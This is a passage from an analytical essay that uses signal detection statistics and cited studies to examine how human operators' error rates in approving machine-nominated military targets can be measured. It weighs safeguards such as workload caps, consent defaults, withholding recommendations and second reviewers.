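*Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) describes a closely related condition, in which a text can influence the labels people give it only through its true category. This condition is reasonable when mistakes are random slips, but it fails when reviewers look at the same misleading image, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

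The failure can be severe. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are invalid. Sixty of these look exactly like valid targets in the imagery, perhaps because the truck is real but its owner is a civilian, and the other 40 look suspicious. Three reviewers each approve 95% of everything that looks valid and 10% of what looks suspicious. Fitting the latent class model will separate the 960 nominations that look valid from the 40 that don't, and these groups will be labeled valid and invalid. The resulting estimates will be an F of 10% and a d′ of 2.9, while the true values are 61% and about 1.4.

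A hundred reviewers would produce the same wrong answer with greater confidence. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* examines how to check that assumption, and *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares models that allow correlated errors. Neither approach can help here, because the reviewers' answers perfectly fit a model with independent errors. Only a reviewer with a different source of information, such as vehicle registration records, could reveal that the groups are wrong.

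The two-population method also assumes that each test performs equally well in both populations, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains. That may well be true of a blood test, but an operator who moves to an area with more valid targets will probably become more willing to approve, which changes both H and F. Loosening the machine's threshold to create a second population would also change how convincing the invalid nominations look. Mixing nominations from both areas in one queue, without labelling them by area, would at least prevent reviewers from adjusting to the area.

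### Sending similar nominations to different operators

Comparing two operators' approval rates is misleading if one of them gets harder nominations. Random assignment removes this difference on average. Suppose operators A and B from the earlier example each receive 1,000 nominations at random from the same queue, and investigators check every approved target. A approves 855 valid nominations and 30 invalid ones, while B approves 891 valid and 60 invalid.

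Both operators received about the same number of invalid nominations, so B's F must be about twice A's, whatever that number is. The number of invalid nominations must be at least 60, because B approved 60 of them, and at most 109, because B approved 891 valid ones. A's F is therefore between 28% and 50%. The range from A's record alone is 21% to 100%.

Sensitivity is harder to compare because it depends on how many nominations were invalid. B's d′ would be slightly higher than A's if 105 were invalid (2.4 against 2.3), but much lower if only 70 were (0.7 against 1.6). Operator C, who approves 855 valid nominations and 60 invalid ones, must be less sensitive than A however many were invalid, because C makes twice as many wrong approvals without approving any more valid targets.

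*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Gentzkow, Chan and Yu, 2021) used this kind of reasoning to study how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Radiologists who diagnosed it more often tended to miss more cases. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer. The paper's explanation is that less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily because they consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. The best operator makes the same adjustment when evidence is poor. The paper describes skill and preference as only "partially identified", which is also true of A and B.

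*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this kind of missing data its name. Its example is bail, where the judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether that person fails to return. The paper also introduced contraction, a method that uses the most lenient decision-makers because they leave the fewest outcomes unknown.

Contraction could show whether operator A adds anything to the machine's scores. An analyst would take the 951 nominations that B approved and remove the 66 with the lowest machine scores, leaving 885, as many as A approved. If more than 30 of those 885 were invalid, A made fewer wrong approvals than the machine's ranking would have produced. If 30 or fewer were invalid, the armed force could have done at least as well by keeping B and tightening the machine's threshold.

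These comparisons require random assignment and decision-makers who follow systematically different rules, conditions that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) states formally. If all operators shared the same lenient habits, comparing them would reveal little about any of them. Random assignment is unlikely where commanders send difficult nominations to their most experienced staff.

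Without random assignment, an analyst could try to use similar approved nominations to predict whether the rejected ones were valid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only under two conditions. The recorded information must account for any link between the operator's decision and whether the nomination was valid, and every kind of nomination must have some chance of being approved and some chance of being rejected. An operator who rejects a nomination after noticing a child in the image breaks the first condition if no database field records the child. A rule against ever approving hospitals breaks the second.

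Randomising the working conditions is more promising for studying request rates. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used a Wisconsin trial in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The paper proved that such a trial can measure the change in error rates between the two conditions, even though it can't measure every error rate in either one. The judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the judge's decisions were not significantly better or worse overall.

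An armed force could randomise the request rate in the same way. If checks on approved targets found twice as many wrong approvals per 1,000 nominations at the high rate, F would have doubled. This comparison works even if investigators miss half of all wrong approvals, as long as they miss the same share at both rates. The share might differ, though, since the people who assess strikes are probably busiest when operators are.

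Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the conditions of one case do not affect decisions on the next. A high request rate is almost certain to break that assumption, because backlogs and fatigue carry over. The armed force would therefore have to randomise whole shifts and analyse each shift as a unit.

### Judging old decisions again

In a delayed replay, reviewers judge a sample of past approved and rejected nominations again, with more time and sources. Unlike checks on strikes, this covers the targets that operators rejected.

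The sample must be weighted to match the full record. Suppose operators approved 9,500 of 10,000 nominations, and a panel replays 300 approvals and 300 rejections. It judges 18 of the approvals (6%) and 150 of the rejections (50%) to be invalid. Dividing 18 by all 168 invalid nominations gives an F of 11%, which is far too low because the panel replayed 60% of the rejections but only about 3% of the approvals. Scaled up to the full record, the sample implies 570 invalid approvals and 250 invalid rejections, so F is about 70%. Sampling error in the approvals alone gives a plausible range of about 59% to 78%.

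The panel's judgement is not ground truth. Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician is always right biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Even a small error by the panel can matter a great deal when most nominations are valid. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are invalid, a panel that recognises all of them but wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, independently of operator A's mistakes, would mark 145 as invalid. A approved about 43 of the 45 wrongly rejected nominations and 30 of the 100 truly invalid ones, so A's F would appear to be 50% when it is really 30%.

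Shared evidence causes an error in the opposite direction. If the panel in the truck example had only the original imagery, it would find the 40 suspicious nominations and overlook the 60 convincing ones, so it would put F at 10% instead of 61%, the same error as in the latent class model.

Doctors who withdraw treatment from a patient with a brain injury never learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) separates such cases from those with a known outcome, scores the known ones in the usual way, and uses experts' guesses only for the rest. A targeting panel could similarly report F twice, once for nominations with strong later evidence and once for all nominations. The gap between the two values would show how much the result depends on the panel's opinion.

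The panel should not know what the operator decided or what the strike hit, since either could influence its judgement. It should judge separately whether the target was valid and whether the evidence available to the operator was enough to tell. F depends only on the first judgement, but the second matters for deciding whether to blame the operator. Waiting can help with both if new intelligence arrives, but some nominations become harder to judge because people move and phones change hands.

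### Perfect scores and small numbers

Operators in seeded tests often approve none or all of the seeds, so analysts must adjust the rate before calculating d′. Under the log-linear rule, 0 of 14 becomes 0.5/15, or 3.3%. Another common rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 of 14 with 0.5/14, or 3.6%. Hautus's simulations favoured the log-linear rule, which tends to understate d′.

Both rules make the result depend on the number of seeds. Suppose an operator with an H of 95% rejects all 14 seeds in a quiet shift and all 42 in a busy one. The log-linear rule gives a d′ of 3.5 for the quiet shift and 3.9 for the busy one, although the operator's observed hit and false-alarm rates are the same in both. An analyst comparing request rates should use the same number of seeds at each or compare the raw counts.

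Hierarchical models deal with small samples by estimating F for all operators together, treating each operator's F as a draw from a common distribution. This pulls extreme estimates toward the group average, most strongly for operators with little data. For example, if F averages 20% across operators with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, one such model would estimate an F of 29% for an operator who approved 4 of 8 seeds and 44% for one who approved 40 of 80.

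This prevents a commander from retraining someone because of a few unlucky answers, but it can also hide a serious problem. An operator who approved all eight seeds would get an estimate of 43%. Someone with an F of 20% would approve all eight about three times in a million, so this operator far more likely belongs to a different distribution from the others. Analysts should also look at the raw counts, or use a model that allows for a separate group who approve everything.

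### Detecting a doubling of wrong approvals

Using seeds at randomised request rates could show whether F doubles as nominations arrive faster. The table gives the number of invalid seeds needed at each request rate for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the 5% significance level. The third column allows for correlation between decisions in the same shift. It assumes 14 seeds per shift and a correlation of 0.05, so 14 seeds provide about as much information as eight or nine independent ones.

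| Change in F | Seeds if independent | Seeds allowing for shifts | Shifts at 60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 435 | About 720 | 52 |
| 10% to 20% | 199 | About 330 | 24 |
| 20% to 40% | 82 | About 140 | 10 |
| 30% to 60% | 42 | About 70 | 5 |

To test for a rise from 20% to 40%, ten operators could each work one shift at 60 nominations an hour and one at 180, in random order. Seeds should make up the same share of the queue at both rates, so the busy shifts would contain more of them. The validity rate must also stay the same, which the organisers could achieve by dividing one stream of nominations among fewer people in the busy shifts. Loosening the machine's threshold would change both the request rate and the mix of nominations.

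Checks on real strikes would be much less efficient. If 10% of nominations were invalid, detecting the same rise would take about 1,140 nominations at each rate, even if decisions were independent and investigators checked every approved target correctly. By then, operators would have wrongly approved about 68 targets. Replay alone would require the panel to re-examine more than a thousand approvals at each rate.

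When F doubles on the seeds, the ordinary approval rate helps explain why. Suppose 90% of nominations are valid, H starts at 95%, and F rises from 20% to 40%.

| Cause of the rise in F | H at the higher rate | Share of all nominations approved |
|---|---|---|
| No change (starting point) | 95% | 87.5% |
| Threshold becomes more lenient | 99% | 93% |
| Operator approves a quarter unread | 96% | 91% |
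| Sensitivity falls, same c | 85% | 81% |

A loss of sensitivity is easy to distinguish from a more lenient threshold or unread approvals because it lowers the approval rate, while the other two raise it. Telling those two apart from approval rates alone would take thousands of nominations, but an analyst who also had review times could detect unread approvals much sooner.

A small replay is still useful for checking the seeds. If operators approve 20% of the seeds but a panel with independent sources finds that they approved 50% of the real invalid nominations, the seeds are too easy or the operators recognise them. The whole trial should be run as an exercise on past nominations, because deliberately overloading people who approve real strikes would endanger anyone the machine had wrongly nominated.

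## Procedures and interfaces that change sensitivity, bias or load

Knowing why wrong approvals rise at high request rates would narrow the choice of remedies. If operators approve nominations without reading them, they need fewer nominations. If they have become too lenient, they need something that raises their threshold for approval. If they can no longer tell valid nominations from invalid ones, they need better evidence or more time. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on people who approve targets, so most of the evidence comes from drone simulations, cockpits and laboratory tasks.

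### Fewer nominations per operator

An armed force can cap the number of nominations each operator receives, but it must also decide what happens to the rest. Suppose sensors pick up 1,000 objects an hour, 50 of them valid targets, and the machine nominates 191 using the looser threshold from the earlier example. If a proper review takes a minute, one reviewer can handle 54 nominations an hour at a utilisation of 0.9. The table compares five arrangements, assuming that reviewers approve 95% of valid nominations and 30% of invalid ones, as operator A does, and that their errors are independent of the machine's.

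| Arrangement | Nominations reviewed | Valid approved (of 50) | Invalid approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who approves the excess unread | 54 of 191 | 48 | 114 |
| Four reviewers | 191 of 191 | 46 | 43 |
| Two reviewers, strict machine threshold | 93 of 93 | 43 | 14 |
| One reviewer, machine threshold tightened until 54 pass | 54 of 54 | 37 | 4.5 |
| One reviewer, cap of 54, excess lapses at random | 54 of 191 | 13 | 12 |

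A cap alone loses most of the valid targets, because the nominations that lapse are a random mix. Tightening the machine's threshold gives the reviewer the same workload but keeps nearly three times as many valid targets, because the machine drops the objects that look least like targets. Reviewing the highest-scoring nominations first and letting the others lapse would have the same effect. Compared with hiring four reviewers, tightening the threshold misses 9 more valid targets but results in 38 fewer wrong approvals. It is the better choice unless missing a target is more than four times as bad as a wrong approval.

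A cap based only on review time is probably too high. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) found that estimates of how many drones one person could supervise fell by up to 67% once they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, and by 36% even in a highly automated system. Equivalent reductions would lower a cap of 54 nominations an hour to 18 or 35, but these figures are only a rough guide because supervising drones is a different job. The queue also needs a limit, because a single batch of 54 nominations would stay within the hourly cap and still overload the operator.

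Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission, with either 7 or 13 unexpected events in half an hour. Most of the drones' waiting time came from operators not noticing that a drone needed them. This kind of delay may matter less in target review, because the operator can see a queue of nominations.

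Some overloaded participants ignored one or more drones, while others tried to keep up with all four. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe one participant of each kind from the same experiment. The one who focused on two drones at a time missed three targets, and the one who tried to manage all four missed six. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but it fits the case for limiting the load in advance instead of leaving operators to cope.

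Software that helps operators plan their work is not a safe substitute for a cap. One version of the display, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested postponing some strikes, produced the worst scores under high load because people requested so many delays that the requests became extra work.

### If nobody answers in time

Under management by consent, the machine acts only if a person approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. An unanswered request therefore counts as a rejection under consent and as an approval under exception.

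The choice between consent and exception can greatly change how many targets are struck, even when the operator's judgment is the same. In the earlier example, where operator A could review only 54 of 180 nominations, consent led to strikes on 28.5% of the valid targets and 9% of the invalid ones. Exception would lead to strikes on 98.5% of the valid targets and 79% of the invalid ones.

The only evidence about an unread nomination is the machine's track record. If 90% of nominations are valid, then under the earlier rule for weighing errors, letting unread ones proceed by default is better only if a wrong approval is less than nine times as bad as a missed target. If verification was feasible, the duty to verify targets makes that default hard to defend however the two errors are weighted.

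Experiments comparing the two defaults are old, small and inconsistent. Cummings and Mitchell summarise two drone studies by Ruff and colleagues. In the first, published in 2002, operators performed best and were most aware of the situation under consent. The second, from 2004, found no difference.

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the system armed and fired weapons unless the operator used a veto that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and a strike on a cancelled target counted as an error. Participants made seven of these errors under high load and one under low load. Based on three opportunities per participant under high load and two under low load, the error rates were roughly 19% and 4%, though the number of opportunities varied between participants.

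Mitchell and colleagues report that management by exception produced the best results on several measures but also more mistaken strikes. The evidence for more mistakes is weak because only three people used each version, the differences between versions were not statistically significant, and people with the most basic display, a plain table of text, also made more errors than those with the two intermediate versions. The effect of load is better supported than the effect of the default.

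Vetoes can also be hard to use. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, asked controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work through future air traffic incidents under management by exception. Early intervention seemed attractive to controllers but was hard to justify and added to their workload, and late intervention was no easier. Someone vetoing strikes could face the same problem, with little evidence early on and little time later.

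Requiring consent does not ensure that anyone checks what the machine proposes. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents, each with a conflict hidden in an air traffic clearance or in the way the automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the machine proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

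Default expiry protects people only if operators are allowed to let requests expire. If a commander expects an empty queue at the end of the shift, operators can satisfy a consent rule by clicking "approve" on every request.

### Withholding the recommendation

An interface can change how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller's experiment with sets of words compared four kinds of AI help with no help. Negative values in the table mean people needed less evidence to say yes.

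| Design | Change in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

None of the designs had a significant effect on d′. The threshold shift still occurred when the exploration tools came with a recommendation, so the recommendation itself seems to have caused it. People who received a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between the ten practice trials and the ten test trials, while those with no AI help or only exploration tools did not.

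The benefit of withholding the recommendation is less certain than it appears in the table. Given the standard error of 0.06, the true change for exploration tools alone could be anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.03, which includes the shift that a plain recommendation produced.

If removing the recommendation raised operator A's c by 0.19 to 0.34, A would approve 19% to 24% of invalid nominations instead of 30%, and 90% to 93% of valid ones instead of 95%. However, an operator who knows that the queue contains only nominations already knows what the machine recommended. To hide this, the armed force would have to mix in objects that the machine had rejected, and adding one for each nomination would double the number of reviews.

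The extra time is a bigger obstacle. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, while those who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds. At 60 nominations an hour, the queueing formula gives an average wait of 27 seconds with the faster design and 3.4 minutes with the slower one. At 80 an hour, one operator could keep up using the faster design, but the queue would grow indefinitely with the slower one.

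At 120 nominations an hour, the slower design could increase wrong approvals. An operator would have time to review only 74, and approving the other 46 unread would raise F to at least 50%. With the faster design, the operator could just about review all 120, at an F of 30%. The slower design therefore makes sense only with a cap on the nomination rate or more reviewers.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes two changes that might take less time. Talbert argues that questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because approval becomes the default if it takes one click and a challenge takes five. Anyone authorising a strike would also have to state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. Talbert cites no trial of either measure.

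Requiring a written reason only for approvals would make rejection quicker than approval, which should discourage careless approval, but it would also add to the load. If operator A approved 53 of 60 nominations in an hour and spent 15 seconds writing each reason, the writing would take about 13 minutes. A hurried operator could paste the same sentence each time, and Talbert acknowledges that such rules can turn into ritual.

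### Explanations and confidence displays

Better displays could raise sensitivity by making the machine's mistakes easier to see. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested this with 131 students, who accepted or rejected a machine's choice between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had up to 25 seconds per mission, and the machine was right 75% of the time. For half of the missions, the display also showed how the machine scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it took into account.

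The fuller display raised d′ and sped up correct decisions. The improvement came entirely from people accepting more correct advice. They caught no more of the machine's mistakes and became more inclined to agree with it. In target approval, that would mean a higher hit rate (H) with no reduction in the false-alarm rate (F).

An operator could use the same gain in sensitivity to approve more valid nominations or fewer invalid ones. If better displays raised operator A's d′ from 2.17 to 2.40, A could approve 97% of valid nominations with F still at 30%, or keep approving 95% and reduce F to about 23%. The students in effect chose more approvals. A commander who installs better displays to reduce wrong approvals would probably have to tighten the threshold as well.

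The machine's mistakes in this experiment were also unusually easy to see. If it had not accounted for rain, for instance, its chart had no rain symbol. A targeting system could show that it selected a truck for its shape and route without showing that the truck belonged to a farmer.

Even visible information is easy to miss. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to spot an error still missed the error because the page was so cluttered. So even if a log records that an operator opened the right image, the operator may not have noticed the problem.

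Telling people the machine's confidence seems to shift their threshold more than it improves their discrimination. In the vehicle experiment, some students also learned whether the machine was "highly" confident (90%) or "somewhat" confident (60%). They agreed with it more when its confidence was high, whether it was right or wrong, but their d′ did not differ significantly between the two levels. Overall, they did no better than students who were not told the machine's confidence.

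Changing the approval threshold with the machine's stated confidence is appropriate if that confidence is accurate. If both types of error are equally bad, an operator should require a likelihood ratio six times as high when the stated confidence is 60% as when it is 90%. But the change is harmful if the machine assigns high confidence to wrong nominations, so Talbert suggests hiding its confidence until the operator has recorded a first judgment.

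Finer gradations of warning may even make people worse at using a good alarm. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), participants with a 90% reliable baggage alarm had a d′ of 1.87 when it gave four levels of warning, below the alarm's own 2.56. They did better than the alarm when it showed only "danger" or "safe". Each level of reliability had only six participants, so the result needs repeating.

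Explanations also don't compensate for having less time, as Tatasciore and Loft found when they shortened the time limit. Better explanations therefore wouldn't let a commander double the request rate without losing some accuracy.

Explanations also reduced Israeli personnel's distrust of the machine in *Black Box Warfare*, and the abstract describes the resulting evaluations as more thoughtful. Greater acceptance could reflect better discrimination or a lower threshold. Suppose 90% of nominations are valid and an explanation raises the overall approval rate from 80% to 86%. H could have risen from 85% to 92% with F unchanged at 35%, or F could have risen from 35% to 95% with H unchanged at 85%.

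Researchers would need to show people valid and invalid recommendations, with and without the explanation, to find out which happened. In Benk and Miller's results, adding an explanation to the recommendation produced the largest shift toward yes and no significant gain in d′, which gives some reason for concern. In the conditions Berger and colleagues analysed, people given explanations were not consistently better at telling good advice from bad.

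### A second reviewer

If a strike needed approval from two independent reviewers, each with operator A's error rates, both would approve 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of invalid nominations and 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% of valid ones. Per 100 nominations, 90 of them valid, adding the second reviewer reduces wrong approvals from 3 to 0.9 and hits from 85.5 to 81.2. Ignoring staff time, the second reviewer is worthwhile if a wrong approval is more than about twice as bad as a missed target.

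Reviewer A could bring F down to 9% alone by being stricter, but would then reject about 20% of the valid nominations, twice as many as the pair reject.

The gain shrinks if both reviewers make the same mistakes. The table shows the effect of increasing the correlation between their impressions of the evidence, among both valid and invalid nominations.

| Correlation | Valid approved by both | Invalid approved by both |
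|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 21% |
| 1 | 95% | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.8, a single stricter reviewer could approve 91% of valid nominations at the same F, so the second person adds almost nothing. Two people looking at the same image could easily have a correlation this high. Giving the second reviewer a different source would probably help more than adding a third reviewer with the same image.

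Knowing that a colleague has already approved the target could also make the second reviewer more lenient. If the second reviewer, like operator B, approved 60% of invalid nominations and 99% of valid ones, the pair's F would be 18% instead of 9%. Talbert recommends that different people find the target and authorise the strike, but this helps only if the second person judges the target independently.

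A second reviewer needs to see only the nominations that the first approved. At 90% validity, that is about 89% of all nominations, so the work nearly doubles. A second review could still be a better use of time than Benk and Miller's slower design, which added 20 seconds to each decision. That added time would cover a second 29-second review of about three-quarters of A's approvals. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, F would fall to 14% and H to 91%, while withholding the recommendation would leave F at 19% or more.

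How an armed force combines the judgments matters as much as whether they are independent. Berger and colleagues compared showing people an AI's advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. In this procedure, a person and an AI judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people who had judged the same cases alone. Across ten datasets, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

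The tiebreaker procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It did about 10 points better when the AI was right and about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. In target approval, the machine is wrong whenever it nominates an invalid target.

Using the same procedure for nominations would be a serious mistake. The machine's nomination would already count as a yes, so approval by either person would be enough for a strike. With two independent reviewers like A, F would be 51%, compared with 9% if both had to approve. The study supports collecting judgments separately, but its tiebreaking rule is unsuitable where wrong approvals are the main concern.

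### When delay costs lives

The strongest military objection to these measures is that a missed or late strike can kill people too. If a rocket launcher is about to fire, waiting endangers whoever is in range. Talbert accepts that machines may need to act faster than people in missile defence or against drone swarms, and that some safeguards must then give way.

The model can account for this objection by treating valid targets lost to delay as misses. Suppose that, of the valid targets both reviewers approve, 2% escape because of the second review. The second reviewer is then worthwhile if a wrong approval is at least about 2.8 times as bad as a missed target, instead of 2. If 20% escape, the threshold rises to almost 10. Missing a target that is about to kill someone is also more serious, which makes a wrong approval less bad by comparison. The case for a second reviewer is therefore weak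 for an active rocket launcher and much stronger for a building that will still be there tomorrow.

Speed can also endanger the side that relies on it. US Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three people. Mitchell and colleagues note that crews often ran the Patriot system under management by exception. Talbert describes reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real forces and the attacking side lost about half of its own forces. An enemy can use decoys to increase the share of invalid nominations, and approving them faster would only waste more weapons.

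Talbert proposes keeping deliberate strikes slow and letting urgent defence run fast, but busy people may treat too many decisions as urgent. In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred to give consent before the automation acted. High workload and time pressure shifted their preference toward letting it act on its own. If commanders respond the same way, they will be most tempted to remove the approval requirement when operators are least able to catch a mistake, so they would need to decide which targets count as urgent before the queue builds up.
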